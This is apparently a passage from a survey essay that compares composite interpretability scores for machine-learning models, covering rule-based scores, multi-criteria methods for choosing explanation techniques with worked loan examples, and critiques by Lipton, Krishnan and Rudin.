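SIRUS, which keeps the rules that recur most often across many randomised trees, comes first without having the best result on any component. It also comes first on the other five datasets, though on the Machine dataset it leads NodeHarvest by only 0.57 to 0.56. RuleFit predicts best on five of the six datasets but has the lowest interpretability score on all six. The comparison does not seem to favour the researchers' own work, since Margot helped to develop the Covering Algorithm, which never comes first.

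Adding and multiplying the components give the same order on Ozone, but not on Machine. NodeHarvest comes second there by Margot and Luta's score because of its good predictivity (0.73) and stability (0.91), even though its simplicity is only 0.04. Multiplying would put it fourth, behind the Covering Algorithm and the regression tree. The difference is greater in one of their classification tests, on predicting the quality of white wine. An algorithm called PART had a predictivity of 0.01, so it was hardly better than the baseline, and a simplicity of 0.01, so its rules were about a hundred times as long as the shortest set. It still scored 0.34 because its stability was perfect, whereas multiplying the components would give 0.0001.

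### What the three components leave to judgement

Margot and Luta measure all three components, so their score is much easier to check than Lin and Chang's points. But several results depend on choices that the measurements don't justify. Wider bins, for example, would make more rules count as identical and so raise stability. The regression tree has a stability of 1.00 on three of the six datasets, although specialists often describe trees as unstable, and it is hard to know how much of that result is due to the bins.

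The simplicity formula divides the shortest total rule length in the comparison by the model's own, so shortening a very long list of rules hardly changes the score. If RuleFit halved the length of its rules on Ozone, its simplicity would rise from 0.01 to about 0.02 and its score by about 0.003. If SIRUS did the same, its score would rise by almost 0.1. A reader might well notice RuleFit's improvement more, since it would remove far more conditions. Simplicity also depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison, as they determine the shortest total.

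Including predictivity is a more basic choice. It lets an algorithm raise its interpretability score by predicting better, even if its rules become no easier to read. There is a case for requiring all three properties. *MOSS* (2025), which presents a method for learning stable rule sets, argues that people should not rely on rules that predict poorly or change greatly after small changes in the data. But it treats accuracy, stability and a small number of rules as competing objectives, and a user who sees all three separately can tell whether a high score comes from readable rules or good predictions.

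Margot and Luta leave the choice of weights open. They also doubt their measure of simplicity, because a hundred one-condition rules have the same total length as one rule with a hundred conditions. Most people could understand any of the short rules immediately, but the long one would be hard to keep in mind. But dozens of the short rules might apply to the same case, whereas the long rule either applies or doesn't.

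*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) uses the same total to measure complexity, but limits both the total and the length of each rule. The length limit excludes the rule with a hundred conditions without requiring a decision about how many short rules it is equivalent to. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for predicting medical and other outcomes, instead reports the number of terms in the model, where a term is either a rule or a single feature with a weight, and the share of terms that involve only one condition or feature. Margot and Luta's hundred short rules would have 100 terms and a share of 100%, while their long rule would have 1 term and a share of 0%. These numbers distinguish the two models but don't establish which is more interpretable overall.

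### Rules that apply at the same time

Total length can also be the same for two models of very different difficulty when all their rules are short. Written as rules, the small decision tree for the refused loan has five conditions:

- If income is at least £45,000, lend.
- If income is below £45,000 and debts are £5,000 or less, lend.
- If income is below £45,000 and debts are above £5,000, refuse.

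Exactly one rule applies to each applicant, and it gives the decision. Now suppose that another model adds up points of risk:

- If income is below £45,000, add 20.
- If income is below £35,000, add 15.
- If debts are above £5,000, add 10.
- If income is below £35,000 and debts are below £10,000, subtract 5.

This model also has five conditions, so it would get the same simplicity score. But all four rules apply to the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. To understand the refusal, the applicant has to add them up and compare the total of 40 with the bank's limit. No single rule shows the effect of income, because income appears in three of them and one of those has the opposite effect to the other two.

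*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) identifies these patterns in models that researchers commonly call interpretable: rules with opposite effects, rules with nested ranges, and many rules applying at once. It examines RuleFit, SIRUS and FIGS on five datasets and concludes that people can read the individual rules, but reconstructing a prediction from all of them can take substantial effort. This matters for Margot and Luta's result because SIRUS leads partly by having fewer conditions than most of its rivals.

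Researchers could add the number of rules that apply to each case to an index, since they can count these rules for every case in a dataset. In 2011, Gacto and colleagues listed the number of rules that fire at the same time among the measures for fuzzy systems, and Alonso and colleagues recommend keeping the average as low as possible. Margot and Luta chose to leave this number out of their score, and weighting the other components equally cannot make up for the omission.

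### A score that leaves accuracy out

Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, extend Margot and Luta's approach in two ways. Their Enhanced Interpretability Score has four components with weights of 0.25: predictive performance, stability, the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Their Rule Understandability Score drops predictive performance and gives the other three a third each:

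RUS = ⅓ × stability + ⅓ × (1 − rule count) + ⅓ × (1 − conditions per rule)

They rescale each of the last two to run from 0 to 1 before combining them, so that fewer and shorter rules score higher. They then plot understandability against predictive performance. A model that is better on both is preferable whatever the weight on predictive performance, though its position on the plot still depends on the weights used in the understandability score.

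Murali Krishnan and Hougen tested their method SR4-Fit and three others on US House elections. One task was to use data such as residents' age and education to predict which party would win a district, and the other was to predict a party's share of the vote. The table gives the average understandability scores.

| Model | Predicting the winner | Predicting the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| SR4-Fit | 0.70 | 0.94 |
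| RuleFit | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the first task, a random forest scores almost twice as high as a single decision tree. This is odd for a measure of understandability, since the forest combines the votes of many trees. Murali Krishnan and Hougen explain that the forest's rules were short, with about two conditions each, which partly made up for its other weaknesses, including a stability close to zero. On the second task, the forest had 8,000 to 9,000 longer rules, and its score fell sharply.

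The forest does well on the first task because the score adds separate components for the number of rules and their length, which Margot and Luta in effect multiply. The total length of a set of rules is the number of rules times their average length, so a model with thousands of two-condition rules has a very large total length and a simplicity close to zero. In the Rule Understandability Score, the same model can get a full third of the score for having the shortest rules, however many it has. Separating the two components addresses Margot and Luta's doubt about one rule with a hundred conditions, but adding them lets short rules compensate for an unreadable number of rules.

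Multiplying the three components would not be a simple fix either, because the rescaling gives a component score of 0 to the model with the most rules and to the model with the longest rules. Each would then score 0 overall, even if it were only slightly worse than the others.

The scores also vary between runs. On the smallest election dataset, with the parties' vote percentages included, SR4-Fit has an Enhanced Interpretability Score of 0.642 and RuleFit has 0.631. The standard deviation across 30 runs is about 0.17 for both, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that one method is more interpretable. SR4-Fit has the highest average score in four of the eight election comparisons, and RuleFit or the decision tree leads in the others.

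Murali Krishnan and Hougen apply both scores only to rule-based models, because other models have no rules to count. Billa et al. also work within one model family at a time, counting non-zero weights in linear models and nodes (branching and end points) in trees.

### Composite Interpretability

Atrey and colleagues wanted a score that works across families of models, including systems made of several parts. Their Composite Interpretability score is the sum of the parts' scores from the formula described earlier, in which a higher score means a less interpretable model. One of their systems turns a review into numbers with TF-IDF, obtains a second opinion on the review from BERT, and uses logistic regression to combine the two into a star rating:

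0.50 (TF-IDF) + 1.00 (BERT) + 0.22 (logistic regression) = 1.72

Adding the parts' scores makes sense to the extent that understanding the system requires understanding every part. It also means that five very simple parts can count as much as one very complex one. VADER, which rates the mood of a text using a fixed list of words and rules, scores 0.20, so five tools like it would together score the same as BERT. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the parts fit together, which the formula does not include.

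Parameter count matters only for BERT, so the other models' scores rest almost entirely on opinion, even though measured properties carry 40% of the weight. In the 1.72 example, only 0.40 comes from a measured quantity, all of it from BERT's parameter count.

Even the measured parameter count is uncertain. Atrey and colleagues report 67,845 parameters for a neural network with layers of 512, 128 and 5 units. A network with those layers has exactly that many parameters if it takes two inputs, but a review converted into word counts would normally supply thousands. The network that classified the reviews was therefore probably larger, though even three million parameters would add less than 0.01 to the score.

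Some of the published scores do not follow from the published ratings. For the neural network, the ratings are 4.00, 4.00 and 4.20, and the highest ratings for any model are 4.60, 4.40 and 4.50. The formula gives:

0.2 × (4.00/4.60 + 4.00/4.40 + 4.20/4.50) + 0.4 × (67,845/183,700,000) = 0.54

Atrey and colleagues print 0.57. Repeating the calculation for all six models gives the following results.

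| Model | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rounding errors are too small to explain the larger differences. Correcting the figures does not change the order of the six models, or of all 26 models and combinations in the study. The paper also gives VADER's score as 0.20 in the table of ratings but 0 in the discussion of the results. Readers can find these mistakes only because Atrey and colleagues published the formula and the ratings behind each score.

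Atrey and colleagues used the score to test whether less interpretable models predict better, and found a weak tendency with many exceptions. On reviews of mobile phones and accessories, the combined system, which scores 1.72, gave the correct star rating 53.70% of the time, compared with 53.82% for BERT alone, which scores 1.00. On office products, the combined system did better than BERT, at 58.97% compared with 55.79%. Naive Bayes with Word2Vec, which scores 1.10, got only 36.10% of the phone ratings right, compared with 44.77% for logistic regression with simple word counts, which scores 0.47. They suggest that naive Bayes does badly here because it assumes that its inputs are independent, which the numbers from Word2Vec are not.

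The weak tendency may also have causes other than interpretability. VADER, at the interpretable end of the scale, got 28.82% of the phone ratings right, but its developers designed it for social media. The version of BERT at the other end had already been trained on product reviews. Part of the gap between them probably reflects how well each tool suited the task, and an interpretable model designed for product reviews might have narrowed it.

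## Letting the decision-maker set the weights

Most of the scores described so far use weights chosen by their designers, but some researchers argue that there is no correct set of weights. They argue that a weight expresses how much the user of an explanation needs one property compared with another, so the user should set it. An applicant refused by a bank mainly needs to know what to change, while the bank's developers need an explanation that matches the model closely enough to reveal its faults, so the two can prefer different methods without either being mistaken.

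Some evidence suggests that needs do vary in this way. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), specialists rated the importance of several evaluation criteria. Their ratings depended significantly on what people would use the explanation for, but not on the type of AI application. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) similarly found no link between users' needs and methods' properties that was consistent across use cases.

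*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) shows how much the ranking of methods can change with the weights. It rates methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and weights the ratings differently for different groups. When comprehensibility counts for 0.6 and usefulness for action for 0.4, counterfactuals score 5.0 and SHAP 3.0. When fidelity counts for 0.5, debugging for 0.4 and efficiency for 0.1, counterfactuals score 3.5 and SHAP 4.9. But the formulas fix these weights in advance, so a user who disagrees with them can't change them.

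Another advantage of taking weights from a user is that researchers can test them. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), ten people chose between pairs of classifiers with different patterns of error, and the researchers inferred from the choices how each person weighed the errors. They then gave each person fifteen more pairs to see how often the inferred weights predicted the choice. Researchers couldn't test Lin and Chang's points this way, because the points don't represent any particular user's preferences.

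### From a list of methods to a ranking

Matejová and Paralič (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*, present a tool that puts this view into practice. They developed it at the Technical University of Košice, and it works in five steps:

1. The user filters a list of 113 explanation methods by attributes such as local or global, model-specific or model-agnostic, and the type of data.
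2. The user supplies scores for the remaining methods on whatever criteria matter, taken from a benchmark, an experiment or a survey.
3. The user sets the weights by rating each criterion from 1 to 10 or by comparing criteria in pairs. Alternatively, a formula called CRITIC calculates weights from the scores.
4. Ten decision methods each rank the candidates.
5. A Borda count merges the ten rankings into one.

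The first step uses much the same attributes as Lin and Chang's scheme, but treats them as requirements instead of awarding points for them. If the user needs a method for images, this step excludes any method that handles only tables, whatever its other advantages.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank manager has to choose between three methods and has scored them out of 10. The scores are invented.

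| Method | Faithfulness | Clarity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| SHAP | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 7 | 8 | 6 |

In pairwise weighting, which comes from the analytic hierarchy process, users rate how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more). The manager answers 2 for faithfulness over clarity, 2 for clarity over speed and 4 for faithfulness over speed, so the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the last answer had been 9, no weights would have matched all three answers. The process would then have produced compromise weights and an inconsistency index. Users normally reconsider their answers if the index is above 0.10.

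CRITIC doesn't ask the manager anything. It first rescales each criterion so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weight of a criterion is then proportional to

σ × Σ(1 − r)

where σ is the standard deviation of its rescaled scores and *r* is its correlation with each of the other criteria in turn. A criterion gets more weight if the methods differ on it and if it ranks them differently from the other criteria. Here σ is 0.5 for all three. The correlation is −0.5 between faithfulness and clarity, −1 between faithfulness and speed, and 0.5 between clarity and speed:

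- Faithfulness: 0.5 × (1.5 + 2) = 1.75
- Clarity: 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.00
- Speed: 0.5 × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25

Dividing by the total of 4 gives weights of 0.44, 0.25 and 0.31. Speed now counts for more than clarity, although the manager considers it half as important.

The next step is to rank the methods using the manager's own weights. The weighted sum of the rescaled scores is 0.64 for the counterfactual, 0.57 for SHAP and 0.29 for LIME.

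TOPSIS, another of the ten decision methods, measures how far each candidate is from an imaginary ideal with the best score on every criterion, and from an imaginary worst case:

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

SHAP is best on faithfulness and worst on the other two criteria, so its weighted scores are 0.57, 0 and 0. Its distance is 0.57 from the worst case and √(0.29² + 0.14²) = 0.32 from the ideal. Its closeness to the ideal is therefore 0.57/(0.57 + 0.32) = 0.64. The counterfactual gets 0.58 and LIME 0.26, so SHAP comes first.

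A weighted product, which uses the weights as exponents, ranks the methods in yet another order. On the original scores, the counterfactual gets 7.1, LIME 6.4 and SHAP 5.7.

With three candidates, a Borda count gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place.

| Method | Weighted sum | TOPSIS | Weighted product | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
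| SHAP | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| LIME | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The counterfactual ranks first. The manager's weights were the same throughout, so the three orders differ only because the methods combine the scores differently. Merging the rankings reduces the influence of any one method, but the tool's ten methods are not independent. Several are variants of a weighted sum, and in one application most of the rankings had correlations of 0.80 or more with one another.

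### Hate speech, diabetes and credit

Matejová and Paralič demonstrate the tool on three use cases. The users in the first two are imaginary, but the scores come from real studies.

| Use case | Criteria | Weights | Borda count | Most often first in sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful images | 5 user ratings | Pairwise | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME (98.5%) |
| Predicting diabetes | 11 benchmark measures | CRITIC | Tree SHAP 19, Kernel SHAP 6, LIME 5 | Tree SHAP (94.3%) |
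| Classifying loan applicants | 23 measures and survey answers | CRITIC | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, Integrated Gradients 2 | LIME (81.5%) |

In the first case, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations of an image classifier from 1 to 7. The imaginary research team gave trustworthiness a weight of 0.476, understandability 0.234, usefulness 0.151, satisfaction 0.088 and informativeness 0.053. All ten decision methods ranked LIME first, SHAP second and Grad-CAM third. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influence a neural network's prediction.

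LIME and SHAP were closer than the unanimous result suggests. Both scored 5.46 for understandability, and LIME led by only 0.02 on usefulness and trustworthiness. With the team's weights, both average about 5.22, and LIME leads by less than 0.01 points. On the published averages, SHAP would have won if a single respondent had rated LIME two points lower for trustworthiness. The Borda count of 20 to 10 is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence because it ignores the margins between methods.

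In the second case, a doctor wants to explain a random forest's predictions of diabetes. Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, comes first under nine of the ten decision methods. The scores support this choice under a wide range of weights, since Tree SHAP is at least as good as Kernel SHAP, the version for any model, on all 11 measures, and LIME beats it on only two.

### CRITIC's weights do not measure importance

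The doctor had many criteria and little experience of weighing them, and so used CRITIC. *Determining objective weights in multiple criteria problems* (1995) introduced CRITIC for decisions where asking people for their preferences is difficult or undesirable. Its weights are objective in that anyone who starts from the same scores gets the same weights, but they contain no information about what the doctor or the patients need.

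Four of the diabetes criteria show what the weights reflect instead.

| Criterion | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Tree SHAP | CRITIC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.227 |
| Faithfulness | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.127 |
| Contrastivity | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.127 |
| Interactivity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Faithfulness and contrastivity have the same weight, although the methods differ much more on faithfulness. Rescaling removes this difference because it sets the lowest score on each criterion to 0 and the highest to 1, however close they were. Representativeness has the largest weight of all 11 criteria, mainly because LIME scores highest on it and lowest on faithfulness, contrastivity and stability, which gives representativeness a correlation of −1 with each of those three.

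Interactivity gets no weight because the three methods tie on it, and a tie can't affect the ranking anyway. But if all three had been equally unfaithful, faithfulness would have had no weight either, and the doctor would have received a winner without any warning that it was unfaithful. A user who switches to CRITIC to save effort replaces their own priorities with weights derived from the data. Wolny (2025) notes that weights from preferences, weights from data and mixtures of the two can lead to significantly different decisions.

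### What the sensitivity tests vary

Matejová and Paralič test each choice by changing the weights. They add the same number, between −0.40 and +0.40, to every weight, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. With twenty such changes and ten decision methods, each use case has 200 tests. The percentages in the table of use cases show how often an explanation method came first in these tests.

Adding the same number to every weight mostly makes the weights more equal. In the hate speech case, the largest increase lowers trustworthiness from 0.476 to 0.29 and raises informativeness from 0.053 to 0.15. The tests never change one weight on its own, as a user with different priorities might. Satisfaction is the only criterion on which SHAP beats LIME, by 5.60 to 5.47. If the weight of satisfaction rose from 0.088 to 0.14 and the others shrank in proportion, SHAP would have the higher weighted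 average. LIME's 98.5% therefore doesn't mean that almost any reasonable user would choose it.

In the credit case, SHAP ranks first with the original weights under nine of the ten decision methods, yet LIME ranks first in 81.5% of the tests. Matejová and Paralič conclude that LIME is the more robust choice. But SHAP ranks first in 18 of the 20 tests with the smallest changes to the weights. LIME dominates when the changes are large, and those changes leave the 23 weights almost equal. At the largest increase, the weight of accuracy has fallen from 0.105 to 0.050, close to the equal share of 0.043. LIME's advantage under nearly equal weights would be no reason to replace SHAP if the original weights had expressed a user's needs.

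The tests also keep the scores, criteria and candidates fixed, so they cannot detect that 70 other respondents might have preferred SHAP, or that the five ratings measure how appealing an explanation is but not whether it is true.

### Setting limits instead of weights

A decision-maker can also state minimum requirements. Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024), in *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model’s Interpretability*, a paper for the DX conference on fault diagnosis, propose a measure for models that people can express as rules. The decision-maker sets four limits, and the model passes for a given class if it has a set of rules that meets all of them:

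- There are at most *P* rules, and no two apply to the same case.
- Each rule covers at least a share τ of the cases in the class.
- At most a share ε of the cases that a rule covers belong to other classes.
- The rules together cover at least a share *T* of the class.

Gauriat and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that uses 4,720 vibration recordings to sort machine-tool spindles into five levels of wear. Suppose a maintenance manager wants one rule per level (P = 1), with no errors (ε = 0), that covers at least 96% of that level's recordings (T = 96%) and so meets a τ of 80%. The tree passes for every level. If the manager raises T to 98%, it fails for level 3, because the best rule covers only 770 of the 798 recordings, or 96.5%. A second rule would cover the other 28, but only if the manager also lowers τ to 3%. The measure includes τ because rules with so little coverage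 may reflect chance patterns in the data.

Unlike a weighted sum, these limits don't let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, and a manager can understand what each one means. But none of them restricts the length of a rule. Gauriat and colleagues also apply the idea to a network that calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds up the contributions. One possible rule for a class is that its total is higher than any other class's. This counts as a single rule even though it uses every feature, so a network with hundreds of features could pass with P = 1 if it was accurate enough. Gauriat and colleagues suggest that finer rules may be possible.

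They also acknowledge that this approach makes interpretability subjective and hard to compare across types of model. The same model can meet one manager's standard but not another's.

### A score from trust and satisfaction

The Košice study used imaginary users, so it doesn't show how the approach works with real ones. Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested a score with staff at Bosch's automotive electronics business in Portugal. The model to be explained was a random forest that predicted demand for components. The researchers chose it over a slightly more accurate model because they considered the other model explainable by nature and wanted to test explanations of a black box.

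Their Degree of Trust-Satisfaction for an explanation method *g* is a weighted average over the raters *r*:

DoTS(g) = Σ w_E(r) × [w_I(r) × T(g, r) + (1 − w_I(r)) × S(g, r)] / Σ w_E(r)

*S* is the rater's average satisfaction with the explanation, rescaled from 0 to 1. *T* is the average change in trust in the model after seeing the explanation, rescaled so that 0.5 means no change. The weight w_I sets how much trust matters compared with satisfaction. The weight w_E ranges from 0.25 for raters with less than three years of experience to 1 for those with more than ten.

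Five Bosch specialists and five academic researchers rated eight kinds of plot. The specialists rated the waterfall plot highest, and the researchers the decision plot. Both plots show SHAP values, so the groups disagreed more about how to draw the explanation than about how to calculate it. The explanations hardly increased trust in either group, although satisfaction was generally higher.

Weighting by experience gave one Bosch specialist a third of the total weight in the group's score. That specialist had four to six years of experience and so a weight of 0.5, while the other four had 0.25 each. Reis and colleagues found that a favourable rating from a more experienced specialist had inflated the waterfall plot's score, and that the specialists agreed little about this plot. They suggest the ALE plot, which shows a feature's average effect on predictions, if agreement matters more. They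 also acknowledge that ten people is a small sample.

### Satisfied users may not understand

Even with a larger sample, the score would measure how people feel about explanations, which may have little to do with what they understand. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants rated explanations and also tried to predict the AI's decisions. Their answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with their success at predicting (0.24 at most). When only 55% of the explanation was correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when it was fully correct. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were likewise satisfied with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information.

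Inferring the weights from ratings doesn't avoid this problem. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that feasibility, trustworthiness and completeness predicted satisfaction especially well. Weights based on this result would favour explanations that people like, including any that mislead them.

Defenders of user-set weights can reply that this is an objection to the criteria, not to who sets the weights. Reis and colleagues say that others can add measures to their formula, and the Košice tool accepts any criterion for which the user has scores. A bank could enter the results of a comprehension test and give them most of the weight. That reply works, but somebody has to measure understanding first. A user who doesn't know that satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding may not ask for the test.

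### Whether personal weights can support a shared metric

A score that depends on one user's weights cannot serve as a metric for everyone. Reis and colleagues call their score comparable between businesses because the same inputs always give the same result, but those inputs are particular people's ratings and weights. If one method scores 0.7 at Bosch and another scores 0.6 at a bank, the difference might reflect a better method, more generous raters or different weights.

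Many supporters of this approach would accept that, since they want to help someone choose and don't need a universal ranking. Researchers could still publish separate scores for faithfulness, stability and comprehension, and each user could apply their own weights to the same scores. Users' preferences may also overlap. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), evaluators ranked trustworthiness and complexity well above objectivity, in line with an earlier survey of experts.

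Personal weights are less helpful when a single decision affects several groups. The bank has to send refused applicants some explanation, even if its lawyers, its developers and the applicants want different things from it. *EARN Fairness* (2024), on the similar problem of choosing fairness metrics, points out that somebody still has to manage the differences after each person has stated a preference. Averaging the weights would be one way to do this, but someone would have to decide how much each person counts, as with Reis and colleagues' weights for experience.

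Another possibility is to infer a range of acceptable weights instead of asking for exact ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, does this by ruling out weights that contradict each rater's past choices. This allowed decisions in 110 more of 4,847 cases than requiring one option to be at least as good on every component. The gain is about 2 percentage points, so most disputes that depended on the weights probably remained open. For some sets of choices, no weights fit, which suggests that a weighted sum doesn't describe how those people decide.

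## The case against a total score

Letting users choose the weights settles who decides how much each property counts, but it still assumes that the properties can be combined into a meaningful total. Some critics reject this assumption because they think "interpretability" refers to several different things, or to nothing precise enough to score. Others accept that researchers can measure properties of explanations, but would report the scores separately.

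### Lipton: one word for several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that many papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded from the literature that the word was ill-defined and that researchers did not share even an unwritten definition. They wanted interpretability for at least five reasons: to trust a model, to find clues about causes, to know whether it would work in new conditions, to give human decision-makers useful information, and to check that decisions were fair.

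They also had different properties in mind. Lipton divides these into transparency, which is about how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which is about what else people can learn from it. Each has several parts.

| Kind | Part | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time |
| Transparency | Decomposability | Every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning |
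| Transparency | Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure and can prove that it reaches a single solution |
| Post hoc | Text | A second model writes a reason for the refusal |
| Post hoc | Visualisation | A plot shows which applicants the model treats as similar |
| Post hoc | Local explanation | LIME lists the features that mattered for this applicant |
| Post hoc | Explanation by example | The bank shows the past applicants that the model treats as most similar to this one |

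Lipton uses this division to test the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and to predict as well as a network it often needs heavily engineered inputs that mean little to people, which makes it less decomposable. Networks usually work on raw inputs that people recognise. They also learn representations that people can plot or use to find similar cases, which gives them an advantage for some post hoc explanations.

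Even a single part of a total score can have two meanings. The simulatability of a decision tree might depend on the size of the whole tree or on the number of questions that apply to one person. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions, but each person answers only ten.

The reasons for wanting interpretability can also conflict. Lipton notes that the US credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay. A model that shows people how to improve their scores may therefore become worse at predicting who will repay.

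Lipton's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers use "interpretable" for several different properties.
2. One model can be better than another on some of these properties and worse on others.
3. Therefore, a claim that one model is more interpretable than another has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the property.

The comparison of linear models with neural networks is good evidence that a model can have some of these properties without the others. But Lipton concludes only that researchers should fix a definition and, for post hoc explanations, state an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. This does not rule out a total score. A household can add its rent to its food bill, although housing and food are very different, because both have prices. To reject total scores, a critic also has to hold that simulatability and decomposability have no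 such common measure. The schemes described so far give little reason to think they have one, since most of the weights come from the designers' judgement.

### Krishnan: pursue the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether people should focus on interpretability at all. Krishnan argues, in part, that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few rules, is a correct formal definition of it. If Krishnan is right, nobody can tell whether a score based on that property is valid either.

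Pedeferri (2021), in a research summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, traces one source of the confusion to the different things people might want to understand: a prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. Describing how a signal passed through a neural network explains what caused the output but need not justify it, just as people do not justify an answer by describing how their neurons fired. A complete record of the loan model's calculations would show how it reached a refusal, but not that the refusal was reasonable.

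Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve these aims. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem therefore rules out solutions that don't involve interpretability. Krishnan concludes that, where possible, people should discuss the aims themselves.

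For example, a bank can check whether its model discriminates by running it on old loans and counting the borrowers in each ethnic group who repaid but whom the model would have refused. Nobody has to understand the model to do this. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that AI whose decisions can be justified serves procedural fairness at least as well as transparent AI, and is better for people who want to challenge a decision or avoid a bad outcome.

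Direct tests have limits, however. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that it is much harder to determine whether a black box is fair to racial or gender groups than whether an interpretable model is. A direct test also finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. For example, an accuracy test did not reveal that the program for sorting posts about atheism and Christianity relied on the word "Posting". If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right that people ask for interpretability where they have failed to quantify a goal, many of those goals will have no direct test.

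Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest for aims that people can already measure, because a score of how well such an aim has been met is more useful than a score of interpretability. Krishnan goes no further than this and, in a passage that Pedeferri quotes, disclaims any "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Rudin: interpretability depends on the domain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretability is specific to a domain, so "there cannot be an all-purpose definition". In her account, designers usually make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful or easier to understand, but the constraints that help in one domain may not help in another. With tables of data, such as loan applications, it often helps to use few features, because people can keep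 only about seven things in mind at once. With photographs it usually doesn't. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For photographs they recommend other designs, such as networks that compare a new picture with past cases. A count of features therefore cannot measure interpretability in every domain, and Rudin expects any other single definition to have the same limitation.

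This is not an argument against measurement. Rudin and colleagues point out that specialists choose from many metrics of predictive performance to suit the problem, and they expect to do the same for interpretability. They would rather use an imperfect measure that helps with the problem at hand than none. Their general recipe for training an interpretable model is to choose the model *f* that makes the following sum as small as possible, subject to any fixed limits on its form:

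average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

For the loan model, the penalty might be the number of questions in a decision tree. If the error is the share of wrong predictions and the weight *C* is 0.01, an extra question is worth adding only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues say developers can set *C* by testing different values on data or by asking users what trade-off they want.

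*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) builds on Rudin's view. It defines a model's degree of interpretability for a given task as how well a given person can understand the model's decision process from the model alone. It also accepts that many metrics could measure this. So Rudin's argument counts against a universal score, but not against a score for credit models that credit analysts have to read.

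The usefulness of such a score would depend on how broad a domain is. Banks could share a metric and compare their results if all consumer lending is one domain, but if each bank's data and staff make a separate domain, the scores would be as local as those based on personal weights. Rudin's contrast between tables and photographs is too coarse to settle how broad a domain is.

### Twelve scores instead of one

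Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) want more measurement, but they argue in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that the result should show to what extent an explanation has each of twelve properties. They drew these properties from earlier work and gave them names beginning with "Co".

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
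| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it shows why this result occurred and not another |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex the features and their interactions are |
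| Presentation | Compactness | How long or large it is |
| Presentation | Composition | How well its format and organisation work |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about probability |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it fits what people already know and believe |
| User | Controllability | How far the user can correct it or interact with it |

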